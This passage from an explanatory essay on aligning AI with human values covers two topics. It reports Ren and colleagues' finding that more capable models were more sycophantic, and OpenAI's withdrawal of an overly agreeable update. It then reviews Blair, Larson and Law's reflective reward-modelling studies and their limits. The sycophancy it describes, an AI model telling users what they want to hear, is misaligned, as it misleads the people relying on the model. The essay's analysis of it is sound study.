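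Another of Ren and colleagues' results is evidence against the idea that greater capability will solve the problem. They measured sycophancy by how often models repeated the answer a user preferred, and gave higher scores to models that did so less. The correlation between these scores and capability was −66.8 per cent, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The correlation was nearly the same (−65.6 per cent) for base models, which developers had not yet trained to chat.

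That trend may not hold for current models, because developers can break it by training specifically against flattery. Flattery was still a problem a year later, when OpenAI had to withdraw its overly agreeable update, but one update does not establish a trend. The correlation does show that greater capability did not reduce flattery by itself. A more capable assistant might know more of the facts that Anna lacks and also be better at telling her what she wants to hear.

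### Watching people reflect

Since no answer key exists for values, another approach is to help people reflect and then ask what they want. Deliberative polls do this with groups. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issue with each other and question experts, and then survey them again.

Suppose 50 of 100 members of Anna's pension scheme oppose investing in arms manufacturers before a weekend of discussion, and 50 oppose it afterwards. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 20 people changed it in each direction. If opposition rises to 70, some members have changed their minds and the group agrees more than it did, but the briefing might have favoured one side. The organisers could check for path dependence by giving two randomly chosen groups the same material in opposite orders. If 70 per cent of one group and 69 per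 cent of the other ended up opposed, the order would hardly matter. If the figures were 75 and 55 per cent, members' views on reflection would depend on the order, so the poll would not have found a single considered view.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, cite research including work on deliberative polling as evidence that reflection gives people clearer and more considered preferences. They built a system that brings some of this reflection into AI training. A person watches a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour and comments on them. A language model then guesses which features she is judging by, suggests others, and prompts her to say whether they matter to her. If her view changes, she can revise her comments. The language model then uses the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new examples, so it serves as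 her personal reward model.

In the first of two studies, 21 students decided whether an agent picking apples in a shared orchard behaved respectfully. Some cared only whether it stayed in its own part of the orchard, while others weighed up to seven features. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. After the conversation, everyone labelled the same 50 cases.

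The system predicted people's labels better than a version without the reflective conversation. In the first study, its accuracy was 68 per cent compared with 59, after adjusting for how common each label was. In the second, it was 65 per cent compared with 53. Seven of the 21 students and one of the nine people in the second study went through the stage for revising their views. In interviews, several said that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect involves.

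People labelled the cases after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether reflection helped them discover what they really valued. If the system had suggested a new criterion, a participant might have used it when labelling, and the system would have predicted her labels well because it already had that criterion. The conversation also gave the system more text to work with, which could improve its predictions even if the participant learned nothing about herself. Separating these explanations would require asking people to label the cases before the conversation and again some weeks later.

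People also often ended up disagreeing with one another. Blair and colleagues measured agreement of 0.34 for respectful behaviour and 0.46 for the car, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both labels were equally common, two people would agree about 67 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Nobody labelled the cases before the conversation, so we can't tell whether it brought people closer together or drove them further apart. For the orchard, a reward model trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance at predicting individuals' labels, even though it had 21 times as much data as the personal models.

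Jain and colleagues remark that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference. If that is true of people's current preferences, no assistance could make them more accurate, and idealisation would have nothing to correct. If it is true only of their preferences after reflection, someone still has to decide how much reflection is enough, and whether the students' average of 16 minutes was sufficient.
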